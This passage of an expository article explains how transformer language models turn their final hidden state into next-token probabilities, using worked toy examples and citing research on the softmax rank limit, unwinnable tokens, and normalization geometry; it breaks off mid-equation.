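# Low-dimensional bottlenecks in transformer output layers

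## How a transformer turns its internal state into a next-token prediction

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which store their internal state in vectors of several thousand numbers and update those vectors over dozens of layers. After the last layer, the model uses only one rescaling and one matrix multiplication to turn a single vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities.

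In 2026 several researchers asked whether the output layer constrains earlier computation by forcing a model that computes in thousands of dimensions to compress whatever matters for the next token into a far smaller region. This compression is usually called a "bottleneck", but people use the term in different ways. Telling the meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer turns its internal state into a prediction.

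### From text to the final hidden state

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the" to illustrate a choice between two likely continuations, "cup" and "glass". A model splits the sentence into tokens and assigns each a position. At every position it starts from an embedding, a vector of d numbers learned for that token during training. The hidden width d is small compared with the vocabulary size V. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the open-weight models in Xu's experiments, both have d = 4,096. Their vocabularies have 128,256 and 151,936 entries, more than 30 times d.

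The vectors then go through the layers, each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, which is how the vector at the last "the" gets information about milk. The MLP layers between them are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time.

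After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position, which is called the final hidden state. Earlier positions affect this prediction only through information that attention has already copied to the last position.

The state vector usually grows before it reaches the final normalization. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) measured the average length of the states in GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B over passages from old books. They left out the first position, where lengths are abnormally large. The average length rose gradually through the layers, jumped in the last block, and dropped at the final normalization.

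### Normalization, unembedding and softmax

The final normalization is the step that removes this growth. Pythia models use a version called LayerNorm, Llama and Qwen models one called RMSNorm. With r for the final hidden state and h for the normalized vector, the formulas for coordinate j are:

LayerNorm: hⱼ = γⱼ · (rⱼ − m) / √(v + ε) + βⱼ

RMSNorm: hⱼ = γⱼ · rⱼ / √(q + ε)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the d coordinates of r, and q is the mean of their squares. The model learns the weights γⱼ and βⱼ in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before applying the learned weights, RMSNorm scales every vector to a length of almost exactly √d, or 64 when d is 4,096, so doubling the final hidden state has almost no effect on the prediction.

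The unembedding, also known as the output layer or LM head, is a matrix W with V rows and d columns, one row per token. The logit, or score, of token i is the dot product of its row uᵢ with the normalized state h, ℓᵢ = uᵢ · h. A token scores high when h points the same way as its row. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓₖ).

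The probabilities produced by this last step depend only on the differences between logits, because ln(pᵢ/pₖ) = ℓᵢ − ℓₖ. Adding 5 to every logit therefore has no effect. In Xu's sentence, the gap between the top two logits might be small. Raising the logits of "cup" and "glass" by the same amount doesn't change which of the two is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can.

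### An example with two dimensions and four tokens

Suppose d = 2, every γ is 1, ε is negligible, and the final hidden state is r = (7, 1). The mean of its squared coordinates is 25, so RMSNorm divides r by 5 and gives h = (1.4, 0.2), a vector of length √2. The rows below give the following dot products and softmax probabilities.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.533 |
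| glass | (2, −1) | 2.6 | 0.357 |
| bowl | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.108 |
| Tuesday | (−2, 0) | −2.8 | 0.002 |

The logit for "cup" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "glass". The large first coordinate raises both logits equally and keeps "Tuesday" well below them, so the gap between "cup" and "glass" depends only on the second coordinate and equals twice its normalized value. A final hidden state of (7, −1) would put "glass" first and swap the top two probabilities. A state of (70, 10) would give the same prediction as (7, 1), because normalization removes the difference in scale.

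The same calculation can be applied to a state from partway through the network. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's last steps to the states between its layers and called the method the logit lens. The resulting guesses converge on the final prediction and often come close to it well before the last layer. This post began the practice of reading intermediate states through the unembedding, though nostalgebraist cautioned that the activations probably hold other information that the logits can't reveal.

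### The hypothesis

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, bases an argument on the linear readout. A state affects the logits only through its dot products with the rows of W, and the top token needs a margin over its competitors. The residual stream also holds information for later tokens and for intermediate computation. Guda treats variation in this information as noise where it falls along directions that separate the top token from its competitors, because it reduces the margin.

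Because normalization fixes the length of the state, a model cannot improve its prediction by making the whole state larger. It has to turn the state toward the right token and away from the others. Guda concludes that a model does best to confine prediction-relevant structure to a few directions, called the prediction interface, and to keep most of its other variation outside them.

The architecture makes the readout linear and discards the internal state's overall length, but it does not limit the readout to a few dimensions. A linear map from 4,096 dimensions can respond to all of them, and fixing a vector's length removes only one degree of freedom, leaving 4,095. Guda gives the same count, about d − 1, and describes the argument as a heuristic for why such a geometry would be sensible, "not why it must occur". Whether trained models have this geometry has to be measured.

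In an early analysis, Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the embeddings and unembeddings of several models. In the wide models, both lay mostly in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. They interpreted this as leaving most of the residual stream free for layers to pass information to each other. Because the analysis covered only weights, it does not establish which directions a running model depends on.

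### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

Elhage and colleagues also describe the residual stream as "bottleneck activations" because all the layers must communicate through it, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In arguments about the output layer, "bottleneck" refers to four other things.

#### A ceiling on the rank of the logits

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The logits for many contexts can be arranged in a table with one row per context and one column per token. As Godey and Artzi (2026) explain in *Lost in Backpropagation*, this table is the product of a matrix of states with d columns and a transposed unembedding matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d.

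In the toy model the ceiling is 2, so the four logits cannot all vary independently. In every context, the logit of "bowl" is a quarter of the sum of the logits of "cup" and "glass", and the logit of "Tuesday" is minus half that sum. Training could change these proportions, but with two dimensions and four tokens, some linear relationships between the logits always remain.

The ceiling on rank can be established without an experiment. Showing that it harms prediction would require natural text whose true log-probabilities have a rank above d (the case that the softmax bottleneck theorem covers) and a measurable loss in prediction caused by the shortfall. Even with this limit, Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to rank the correct token first and give it the right probability to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. The toy weights do not achieve this because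 the row for "bowl" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three rows, so no state ranks it first. If the rows were spread around a circle, every token would be ranked first by some state.

#### A small effective dimension of the states

A model with 4,096 coordinates need not use them all. Over many prompts its states may vary mostly along a handful of directions, just as points scattered near a line in a room have three coordinates but roughly one dimension. The participation ratio puts a number on this. Take the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the states along their principal axes and compute

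PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For variances (10, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 13 and the sum of squares is 103, so the participation ratio (PR) is 13²/103 = 169/103, or about 1.6. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, whatever their size. The ratio is a soft count of directions, and other counts can differ a good deal from it. For example, covering 90% of the total variance in (10, 1, 1, 1) takes three directions.

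A participation ratio in the tens, in a model with thousands of coordinates, would show this kind of bottleneck if the ratio stayed that low as the prompts became more numerous and varied. The number of prompts matters because n prompts give n points, which vary along at most n − 1 directions, so two hundred prompts cannot reveal a dimension in the thousands even if it exists.

#### Few directions with a causal effect on the output

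A direction's variance also does not reliably show how important it is. In the example above, the first coordinate could vary widely across contexts while the nearly constant second coordinate still determined the choice between "cup" and "glass". Finding out what a direction does requires changing the state along it and observing how the prediction changes.

Two tools serve for this. The singular directions of the unembedding are orthogonal directions of the state, ordered by how strongly W amplifies them: a step of length 1 along the i-th moves the logits by a distance σᵢ, its singular value. KL divergence measures how far the prediction has moved, from p to p′:

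KL(p‖p′) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p′ᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and p′ generally changes the value.

In the toy model, the singular directions happen to be the coordinate axes, with singular values of about 3.6 and 1.4. (Xu first subtracts the part of a change that is equal across all logits, since softmax ignores it; doing so here would reduce 3.6 to 3.3.) If we edit h directly after the normalization, lowering its first coordinate by 0.4 moves the logits by 1.44 and changes the prediction by 0.012 nats. Lowering the second coordinate by the same amount moves the logits by only 0.57, but it swaps the two leading tokens and changes the prediction by 0.070 nats, about six times as much. The direction that W amplifies less has the larger effect on the prediction here, so counting strongly amplified directions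 cannot replace an intervention.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) tests a single direction associated with the unigram prior, which is the frequency of each token regardless of context. In Llama-3.2-3B, on 200 passages of WikiText, shifting the state just before the unembedding along this direction moved the prediction steadily toward the unigram distribution or away from it, depending on the sign of the shift. Random shifts of equal size left the prediction's distance from that distribution about the same. They may still have reordered the most likely tokens, which would hardly change this distance.

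Even a cleaner result of this type would provide only half the evidence needed to show a causal bottleneck. The other half is showing that changing everything outside the chosen few directions barely affects the output. The location of the change in the network also matters. The rest of the network may compensate for or amplify a change at an earlier layer, but nothing can compensate for a change made after the final hidden state.

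#### Training signal lost on the way back

During training, the gradient of the loss passes backward through the unembedding. Its value for each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the token that came next. In the example, if the next token is "cup", the gradient on the logits is (−0.47, 0.36, 0.11, 0.00). Multiplying by the transposed unembedding gives the gradient on the two-dimensional state, (−0.11, −0.82). The update goes against this gradient, so it mostly raises the second coordinate. Some error patterns are lost in the multiplication. For instance, a gradient of 2 on "bowl" and 1 on "Tuesday" becomes (0, 0), so none of it reaches the layers below.

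When V is thirty times d, the patterns that vanish span far more dimensions than those that survive. Godey and Artzi measured 95–99% of the norm of the logit gradient in the vanishing part, across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. Because the vanishing and surviving parts are at right angles, their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the full gradient. The surviving part therefore has 31% of the full norm when the vanishing part has 95%, and 14% when the vanishing part has 99%. This agrees with the cosine similarities of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the full gradient and the surviving part. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, paraphrases the result as 1–5% of the norm surviving, which is too low.

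Murugan's main point does not depend on that figure. The part of the gradient that fails to reach the state still updates the unembedding matrix, so it changes both later predictions and the set of patterns that can get through at later steps. A large missing part is therefore not yet evidence of harm. Weakening only the signal that returns to the layers, while leaving the logits and the unembedding's own updates unchanged, would show how much training depends on the signal that already arrives. Stronger evidence of harm would be a model that receives the missing part by another route and then learns better than a well-tuned ordinary model. Murugan tried several such routes in very small models, and none gave a reliable gain.

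## What the rank limit of the output layer rules out

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that the limit on the rank of the logits restricts which predictions a language model can make. They studied recurrent networks with a few hundred dimensions, but their argument uses only the final linear map and softmax, so it also applies to transformers.

### The softmax bottleneck theorem

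Suppose the true next-token distribution in each of N contexts gives every token a positive probability. The logarithms of these probabilities form a table A with N rows and V columns. The model's logits form a table L = HWᵀ, where H holds one normalized state per row. The theorem concerns whether any choice of H and W gives the true probabilities in all N contexts.

Softmax gives the same probabilities when a constant is added to every logit in a row, so the model is right in every context exactly when L equals A with some constant added to each row. Adding these constants means adding a table whose columns are all the same. That table has rank at most 1, so every table of logits that gives the true probabilities has rank at least rank(A) − 1. L has rank at most d, so if d < rank(A) − 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are. Conversely, Yang and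 colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network can be exactly right in every context if d is at least the lowest rank A can have after a constant is added to each row.

A case with three contexts and three tokens is small enough to check by hand.

| Context | cup | glass | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea into the | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| She poured the wine into the | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
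| She poured the soup into the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The logarithms are −0.22 for 0.8 and −2.30 for 0.1, and the table they form has rank 3. Adding 1.61 to every entry turns the first row into (1.39, −0.69, −0.69) and the other two into reorderings of it. The three rows now add up to zero, so the rank is 2 and one dimension is too few. With d = 1, each token's row in W is a single number, and the token with the middle number can never score above both of the others. Two dimensions are enough, because if the three rows of W are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the center, a state of length 1.39 pointing at a corner gives the required logits.

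The theorem applies only if the true table has a high rank; a vocabulary larger than d is not enough. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the table for natural language does have a high rank, but acknowledged that this is difficult to prove because nobody has access to the true distribution. They pointed out that small differences in context change predictions a great deal. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on U.S. domestic history. They also doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could be combined to produce all the others, as a low rank would require. The rank could in principle be as high as V, around 100,000, while models of the time had a few hundred dimensions. A width of 4,096 makes the possible gap smaller but is still well below that maximum.

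The theorem also concerns exact equality. A table of full rank can lie very close to one of much lower rank, and then the unavoidable error is tiny. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) describe two earlier results in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Ganea and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable loss falls as the rank of the output layer rises, but Sainath and colleagues cut a speech recognizer's parameters by 30–50% with a low-rank output layer and saw no increase in word errors.

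*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the error caused by the rank limit. The method collects the frequencies of the tokens that follow a set of strings in the training data, then fits a table of logits to them, constrained only to have rank at most d. The fit doesn't involve a transformer, so any error left by a perfect fitting procedure must come from the rank limit. The sample needs many more than d strings, because a table with d or fewer rows always has rank at most d.

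### The unembedding keeps the whole state

The word "bottleneck" suggests that something is lost on the way out. In the forward direction, the unembedding loses almost nothing. W turns d numbers into V numbers, and V is much larger than d. If W has rank d, no two normalized states give the same logits, and one can compute the state back from them:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀℓ

The probabilities determine the logits up to a shared constant, so they also determine the state, except possibly its position along one direction. Moving the state in that direction would change all the logits by the same amount, leaving the probabilities the same.

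In the toy model of the previous section, the state can be recovered from the output probabilities, which were 0.533 for "cup", 0.357 for "glass" and 0.108 for "bowl". The gap between the logits of "cup" and "glass" is ln(0.533/0.357) = 0.4. It equals twice the second coordinate of the state, so that coordinate is 0.2. The gap between "cup" and "bowl" is ln(0.533/0.108) = 1.6. It equals the sum of the two coordinates, so the first is 1.4. These are the coordinates the model started from.

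The output layer is narrow only in comparison with the vocabulary. All the distributions over V tokens form a space of V − 1 dimensions, and a model can reach only a surface of at most d dimensions inside it. The rank limit does not support the claim that the bottleneck is much narrower than d, such as tens of dimensions. Training may still produce a W that amplifies some directions so weakly that they hardly matter, but the rank limit does not imply this.

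### Tokens that can never come first

Even within d dimensions, the arrangement of the rows of W determines which predictions are possible. In the toy model, "bowl" never ranks first in any state, because its logit is always a weighted average of the other three logits (3/8 of "cup", 3/8 of "glass" and 1/4 of "Tuesday"), and an average cannot exceed the largest of its inputs. The same holds for any token whose row lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Grivas and colleagues credit this result to Demeter and colleagues, who found such tokens in small language models in 2020.

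Some output layers add a learned constant, or bias, to each logit, which changes the condition. With a bias of 1.1, "bowl" would have the highest logit at the state (−0.34, 1.37), 0.76 compared with about 0.69 for the next-highest tokens. Llama, Qwen and Pythia models have no such bias.

Being able to produce every ranking of the vocabulary is a stricter requirement than being able to put any token first. The four tokens in the toy model could be ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of those orders occur, because turning the state through a full circle changes the order 12 times, each time by swapping two tokens adjacent in the ranking. Grivas and colleagues describe the general rule that, for a given number of tokens and dimensions, with or without biases, the weights affect which orders are possible but not how many (leaving aside special alignments of the rows). All orders are possible only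 when d is at least V − 1.

Grivas and colleagues tested real models for unwinnable tokens by searching, for each token, for a state that ranks it first. A fast method starts from the token's row and repeatedly reflects the state across the boundary with whichever token currently outranks it. If that fails, a slower linear program either finds a state that ranks the token first or proves that none exists with coordinates between −100 and 100. None of the seven language models they checked, from the BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, had an unwinnable token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. All 13 came from the Helsinki OPUS collection, whose models have 512 dimensions and output biases. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and fragments of garbled text. Only two were word stems, one of which, "erecti", appears in rare or misspelled clinical words.

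Width mattered less than one might expect. With 10,000 tokens and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no unwinnable tokens once d passes about 30. Small translation models trained to imitate larger ones had as few as 256 dimensions, yet their tokens were easier to verify than those of the larger models, which had 1,024. Results also varied between models that differed only in their random seed. In one group of Chinese–English models, 8, 3 and 366 tokens needed the slow method. Grivas and colleagues suggest that if a winning state is hard to find with a search algorithm, it may also be hard to reach through training. If so, some tokens could be possible but difficult to produce, which they left for future work.

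### Groups of tokens that can lead together

Several continuations are often plausible, so it matters which groups of tokens can rank highest together. Without biases, the test for a single token extends to groups: a group can outrank all other tokens exactly when the convex hull of its rows does not touch the convex hull of the other rows. If the hulls share a point, that point is a weighted average of the group's rows and also of the other rows. Its dot product with any hidden state is therefore a weighted average of the group's logits and also of the other tokens' logits, so the group's logits cannot all be higher than the others. If the hulls do not touch, a hyperplane separates them, and a hidden state perpendicular to it and pointing toward the group's side ranks the group first.

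This condition leaves a great deal possible. Give every token a different number t and place its row on what mathematicians call the moment curve, at (t, t², …, t²ᵐ), which takes d = 2m dimensions. To put m chosen tokens with numbers s₁, …, sₘ on top, consider the polynomial

f(t) = −(t − s₁)²(t − s₂)² ⋯ (t − sₘ)²

The polynomial f is zero for the m chosen tokens and negative for all others. Its coefficients serve as the state, except for the constant term, which can be left out because it doesn't affect the softmax output. The m tokens then tie for first place. To give them unequal probabilities, one can multiply f by a large factor and add a polynomial of degree m − 1 that passes through the desired log-probabilities. A large enough factor brings all m probabilities as close to their targets as desired.

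By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two sets whose convex hulls meet, and the smaller set has at most d/2 + 1 points. If the points are token vectors, the tokens in one set cannot all score higher than those in the other. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, every arrangement of token vectors therefore has some group of at most 2,049 tokens that cannot all score higher than the rest. The best arrangement lets any group of 2,048 do so.

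The moment curve proves what is possible in principle, but a real model could not use it. Even for m = 1, with 100,000 tokens numbered from 1 upward, a token's neighbor has a logit 1 lower than the token's own, while the farthest token's logit is lower by up to ten billion. Most models run on 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant digits.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, study more ordinary matrices. They ask whether a model can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens, ignoring the rest of the distribution. Their theoretical bounds show that even a randomly initialized unembedding can do this for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result. They also derive an upper bound on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. These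 results lead them to question whether the softmax bottleneck significantly limits language models.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, outlines a proof that appears to be theirs. Let Wₛ be the m rows of W that belong to the chosen tokens, and z the list of logits they should have. The state

h = Wₛᵀ(WₛWₛᵀ)⁻¹z

gives the chosen tokens exactly those logits. What remains is to show that the other V − m tokens, whose logits nobody has controlled, probably stay lower.

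As a rough estimate, suppose that the rows have length 1 and random directions, and that each of the m chosen tokens should have the logit c. The state then has a length of about c√m, and its dot products with unrelated rows have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about c√(m/d). The largest of V such dot products is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations, which is less than c as long as m is below d/(2 ln V). With Llama-3.1-8B's width and vocabulary, this limit is about 170 tokens. It is an estimate for random rows, not one of Basri and Jacobs's bounds. It is far below 2,048, but it assumes an unoptimized matrix, and a typical next-token choice has far fewer than 170 serious candidates.

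Even if a suitable state exists, a network may not be able to learn to produce it. The formula requires inverting a matrix that changes with every context, and the LessWrong post calls it implausible that trained networks do this. Its author trained a tiny network with one hidden layer on a related task: given a set of tokens, assign equal probability to those tokens and almost none to the rest of a vocabulary much larger than the state. Gradient descent found a different solution, in which each token had a small set of active coordinates. The hidden layer marked every coordinate used by any token in the input set, and a token received the highest logit when all its own coordinates were marked. Occasionally, all the coordinates of a token outside the set were marked too, and that token took a share of the probability. This scheme is known as a Bloom filter. The author has no evidence that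 large language models use it. The experiment shows only that training can find a compact solution to a simplified version of the problem.

A model can give accurate probabilities to the leading tokens and still have a high training loss, because the loss also depends on every unlikely token that does occur. Godey and Artzi's proof that two dimensions are enough for the top token provides an extreme example. Suppose 1,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, and the state gives one of them a probability of about 0.8 and its two neighbors about 0.1 each. The logit of the token on the opposite side is then roughly 210,000 below that of the top token. If that opposite token ever came next, the loss would be about 210,000 nats. A model with thousands of dimensions is nowhere near this extreme, but the example shows why a result about the top m tokens is not enough to determine how much the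 rank limit raises the loss. That depends on how well the model can approximate the rest of the distribution at the same time. The tail often matters less for generating text, because many decoding methods discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) list Grivas and colleagues and Basri and Jacobs among the works showing that the bottleneck partly impedes expressivity in practice. Both works give more support to the opposite view, since Grivas and colleagues conclude that most practitioners need not worry about unwinnable tokens, and Basri and Jacobs doubt that the rank limit matters much.

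### Distributions with more than one mode

The strongest case for a practical limit comes from groups of only two tokens. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, use a sentence in which a jester, after debating whether to bow to the woman or the king first, decides on one of them. Either word would be a good continuation. In many models, however, the rows for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form approximately a parallelogram, because contexts that favor "queen" over "king" tend to favor "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. If the parallelogram is exact, then

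u(king) + u(woman) = u(queen) + u(man)

and the corresponding logits obey the same equation in every context. "King" and "woman" can then never both score above "queen" and "man". In terms of convex hulls, the line between the first two words crosses the line between the other two.

This limit holds for any d because it comes from how training arranges the rows, so making the model wider would not remove it as long as training kept the parallelogram. For rows in general position, Radon's theorem rules out only some groups, and in a wide model the smallest of these can have up to about d/2 tokens. An analogy rules out a group of two because its four rows lie in a single plane.

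Its severity depends on how exact the analogy is. Write ε for the difference between the two sides of the equation. Then

p(king) · p(woman) / (p(queen) · p(man)) = exp(h · ε)

Chang and McCallum work through a case in which ε is at most 0.01 long and the state at most 20 long. The ratio can then be no higher than e^0.2, or 1.22, so both wanted words can be only slightly more likely than both unwanted ones. The constraint weakens quickly as ε gets longer. A state of length 64, which RMSNorm produces at d = 4,096 before it applies the learned weights, could make both wanted words 100 times as likely as both unwanted ones if ε were 0.15 long, but it would have to point almost entirely along ε. If ε were 1.5 long, about a tenth of the state's length in that direction would be enough.

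Chang and McCallum show GPT-2 assigning probabilities of 0.70 to "king", 0.15 to "queen", 0.05 to "woman" and 0.02 to "man". Taken at face value, these make the product for "king" and "woman" about 12 times the product for "queen" and "man", whereas an exact parallelogram would force the two products to be equal. GPT-2's output rows for these words therefore don't form an exact parallelogram, and its error may come from choosing a poor state as well as from the geometry. Chang and McCallum say that the correct ranking is possible in theory when the analogy is inexact, but that models may fail to learn it. When they let the model combine several states, it gave "king" 0.50, "woman" 0.40 and the other two words 0.01 each, which raises the ratio of the products to 2,000.

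Such output layers, like the mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues introduced and the altered output function in *Sigsoftmax* (2018), also remove the rank limit, so a gain from using one does not by itself show which limitation had reduced performance. Chang and McCallum cite work by Parthiban and colleagues, which found that the rank theorem alone could not explain the gains from mixtures of softmaxes.

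### Entanglement between unrelated tokens

The rank limit is also a proposed explanation for subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up the other model's unrelated preferences, such as a fondness for owls. On this account, V tokens in d dimensions have to share directions, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of a number such as "087". Training on that number would then make "owl" more likely.

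The rank limit forces some overlap between the rows for different tokens, but only a small amount. Among 128,256 rows of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of 0.015 or more in absolute value, and rows in random directions typically overlap by about that much. If a state moves along the row for "owl" until that token's logit has risen by 5, the logit of a token with an overlap of 0.015 rises by 0.08, which raises its odds by about 8% against a token whose logit has not changed. The state can avoid even this by moving in a slightly different direction, unless the two rows are parallel. A strong link between "owl" and "087" would therefore have to come from what the model learned.

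The original evidence for the link was also indirect. Mentioning owls made "087" more likely at a later position in the text, which could happen through many routes inside the network. A critic proposed more direct checks: asking the model to repeat "owl" and seeing whether the probability of "087" rises more than that of other numbers at that same position, comparing the two tokens' rows, or removing the owl direction from the embedding of "087" and seeing whether the connection weakens.

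## What normalization forces and what it leaves free

The rank limit allows predictions to vary in up to d dimensions. The only other fixed restriction between the final hidden state and the logits is the final normalization, which removes one or two dimensions, depending on the type. People still often start from normalization when arguing that predictions occupy a much narrower region, because a state of fixed length can change only in direction.

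### Counting the lost dimensions

RMSNorm rescales every state to length √d before applying the learned weights. Vectors of that length form a sphere whose surface has d − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two.

LayerNorm removes one more dimension. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm as three steps: removing the state's component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), scaling the remainder to length 1, and multiplying it by √d. This leaves d − 2 dimensions, or 4,094 when d is 4,096.

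In the two-dimensional toy model, RMSNorm lets the state lie anywhere on a circle, while LayerNorm would leave only two possible outputs. LayerNorm turns (7, 1) into (1, −1), because the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, and it gives the same result for every state whose first coordinate is the larger one. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the loss of one direction is negligible, and trained models hardly use that direction. Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states have on average no component along the uniform vector, even in models trained with RMSNorm, which doesn't remove it.

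*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) calculates how normalization changes the effective complexity of the weight matrix that follows it, as measured by the local learning coefficient. LayerNorm lowers this coefficient by m/2 for a matrix with m rows. An ordinary parameter contributes one half to the coefficient, so the reduction is equivalent to removing one parameter per row. RMSNorm causes no such reduction because its outputs lie on a sphere, which still spans all d dimensions.

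The learned weights γ then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves for both versions. LayerNorm's β shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin. Stretching removes no dimensions unless a weight is exactly zero, but a weight near zero could make a coordinate almost useless. Because γ multiplies the coordinates just before the unembedding matrix does, Xu folds γ into that matrix. The states then lie on a sphere again, and any unequal treatment of directions appears in the singular values of the combined matrix, which training determines.

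Normalization itself treats the remaining directions equally. For RMSNorm without the learned weights, the derivative at a state r is

J = (√d / ‖r‖) · (I − rrᵀ/‖r‖²)

Normalization removes a small change along r and multiplies a small change in any of the d − 1 perpendicular directions by the same factor, √d/‖r‖. The formula therefore doesn't amplify a few of these directions more than the thousands of others.

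### Thin shells and effective dimension

Before normalization, states can have any length, but random high-dimensional vectors tend to have similar lengths anyway. If a vector has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, its squared length is a sum of d terms with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 4,096, the squared length has mean 4,096 and standard deviation about 90.5, so the length is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Such vectors lie in a thin shell around the origin, an effect known as norm concentration.

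The same calculation works for Gaussian states with unequal variances λᵢ along their principal axes, as long as their mean is zero. The squared length then has mean Σλᵢ and variance 2Σλᵢ². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

relative spread of ‖r‖² = √(2Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = √(2/PR)

where PR is the participation ratio. When the spread is small, the relative spread of the length is half as large, or 1/√(2·PR). The following values are for equal variances in the active directions.

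| Participation ratio | Relative spread of the length |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.1% |

Under these assumptions, a thin shell is a sign of many active dimensions, because states that vary along only a few directions would differ widely in length.

States with a large shared mean can form a thin shell even if they vary along few dimensions. Suppose all states share a mean of length 64 and vary around it along just four directions perpendicular to it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their squared lengths average 4,100 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so their lengths vary by about 0.03%, far less than those of the full 4,096-dimensional Gaussian. Normalization can also hide a small dimension because it gives all states the same length, even if they are confined to a circle. One therefore can't infer a small effective dimension from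 a thin shell, and can infer a large one only if the mean is near zero and the lengths were measured before normalization.

### Guda's length measurements

Guda measured the lengths of raw states in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using 40 short questions per model and averaging over the layers after the embedding. The standard deviation was between 2.3% and 3.6% of the mean length, roughly two to three times the spread expected for the length of a standard Gaussian vector with the same number of coordinates. The largest ratio, 3.16 in Llama 70B, exceeded Guda's cutoff of 3, but Guda attributed this to the model's 4-bit precision and counted it as a pass.

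If the states were zero-mean Gaussian, these spreads would correspond to participation ratios between about 390 and 950. But across all 224 such questions, Guda found that the states varied along only about four effective dimensions, apart from the prediction direction. Zero-mean states with so few effective dimensions would vary in length by about 36%, ten times as much as the measured states did. A large component shared by all the states would reconcile the two results. Such a component is likely, because Guda took each state at the last token, and the two yes-or-no questions that Guda prints in full both end with "Final answer:". Guda also notes that a few coordinates, known as massive activations, have very large values that stay roughly constant across inputs.

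The spread also fell with width, roughly as d to the power −0.50 ± 0.18, which Guda takes as agreement with norm concentration. A shared mean would give the same exponent if neither the typical size of its coordinates nor the amount of variation along it depends on d. Its length would then grow as √d, so the relative spread would fall as 1/√d.

The thin shell constrains the length of the whole state, so a model can still shrink variation in part of the state. It therefore doesn't support Guda's argument that a model can't shrink the variation that would interfere with its prediction and must turn it away from the readout instead. Suppose a state has a constant part of length 60 and a perpendicular, variable part of length 10. Halving the variable part changes the total length only from 60.8 to 60.2, so the states stay in a thin shell, and the variable part is still about half its original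 size after normalization. This turns the state toward its constant part, but it weakens the interference without moving it to other directions.

In a forum post about the work, Guda says that the thin shell makes the signal-to-noise explanation plausible, but that the dimensionality measurements don't establish it.

### The stream grows, but its normalized copies do not

The vectors at one layer can lie in a thin shell even if their lengths change greatly between layers. Each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalized original, so normalization doesn't reset the stream's length. Heimersheim and Turner described the growth of this length in 2023, and the measurements by Ning and colleagues in the first section show the same pattern.

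The growth follows from the addition. When a layer adds an update f to the state r, the squared length becomes

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·f + ‖f‖²

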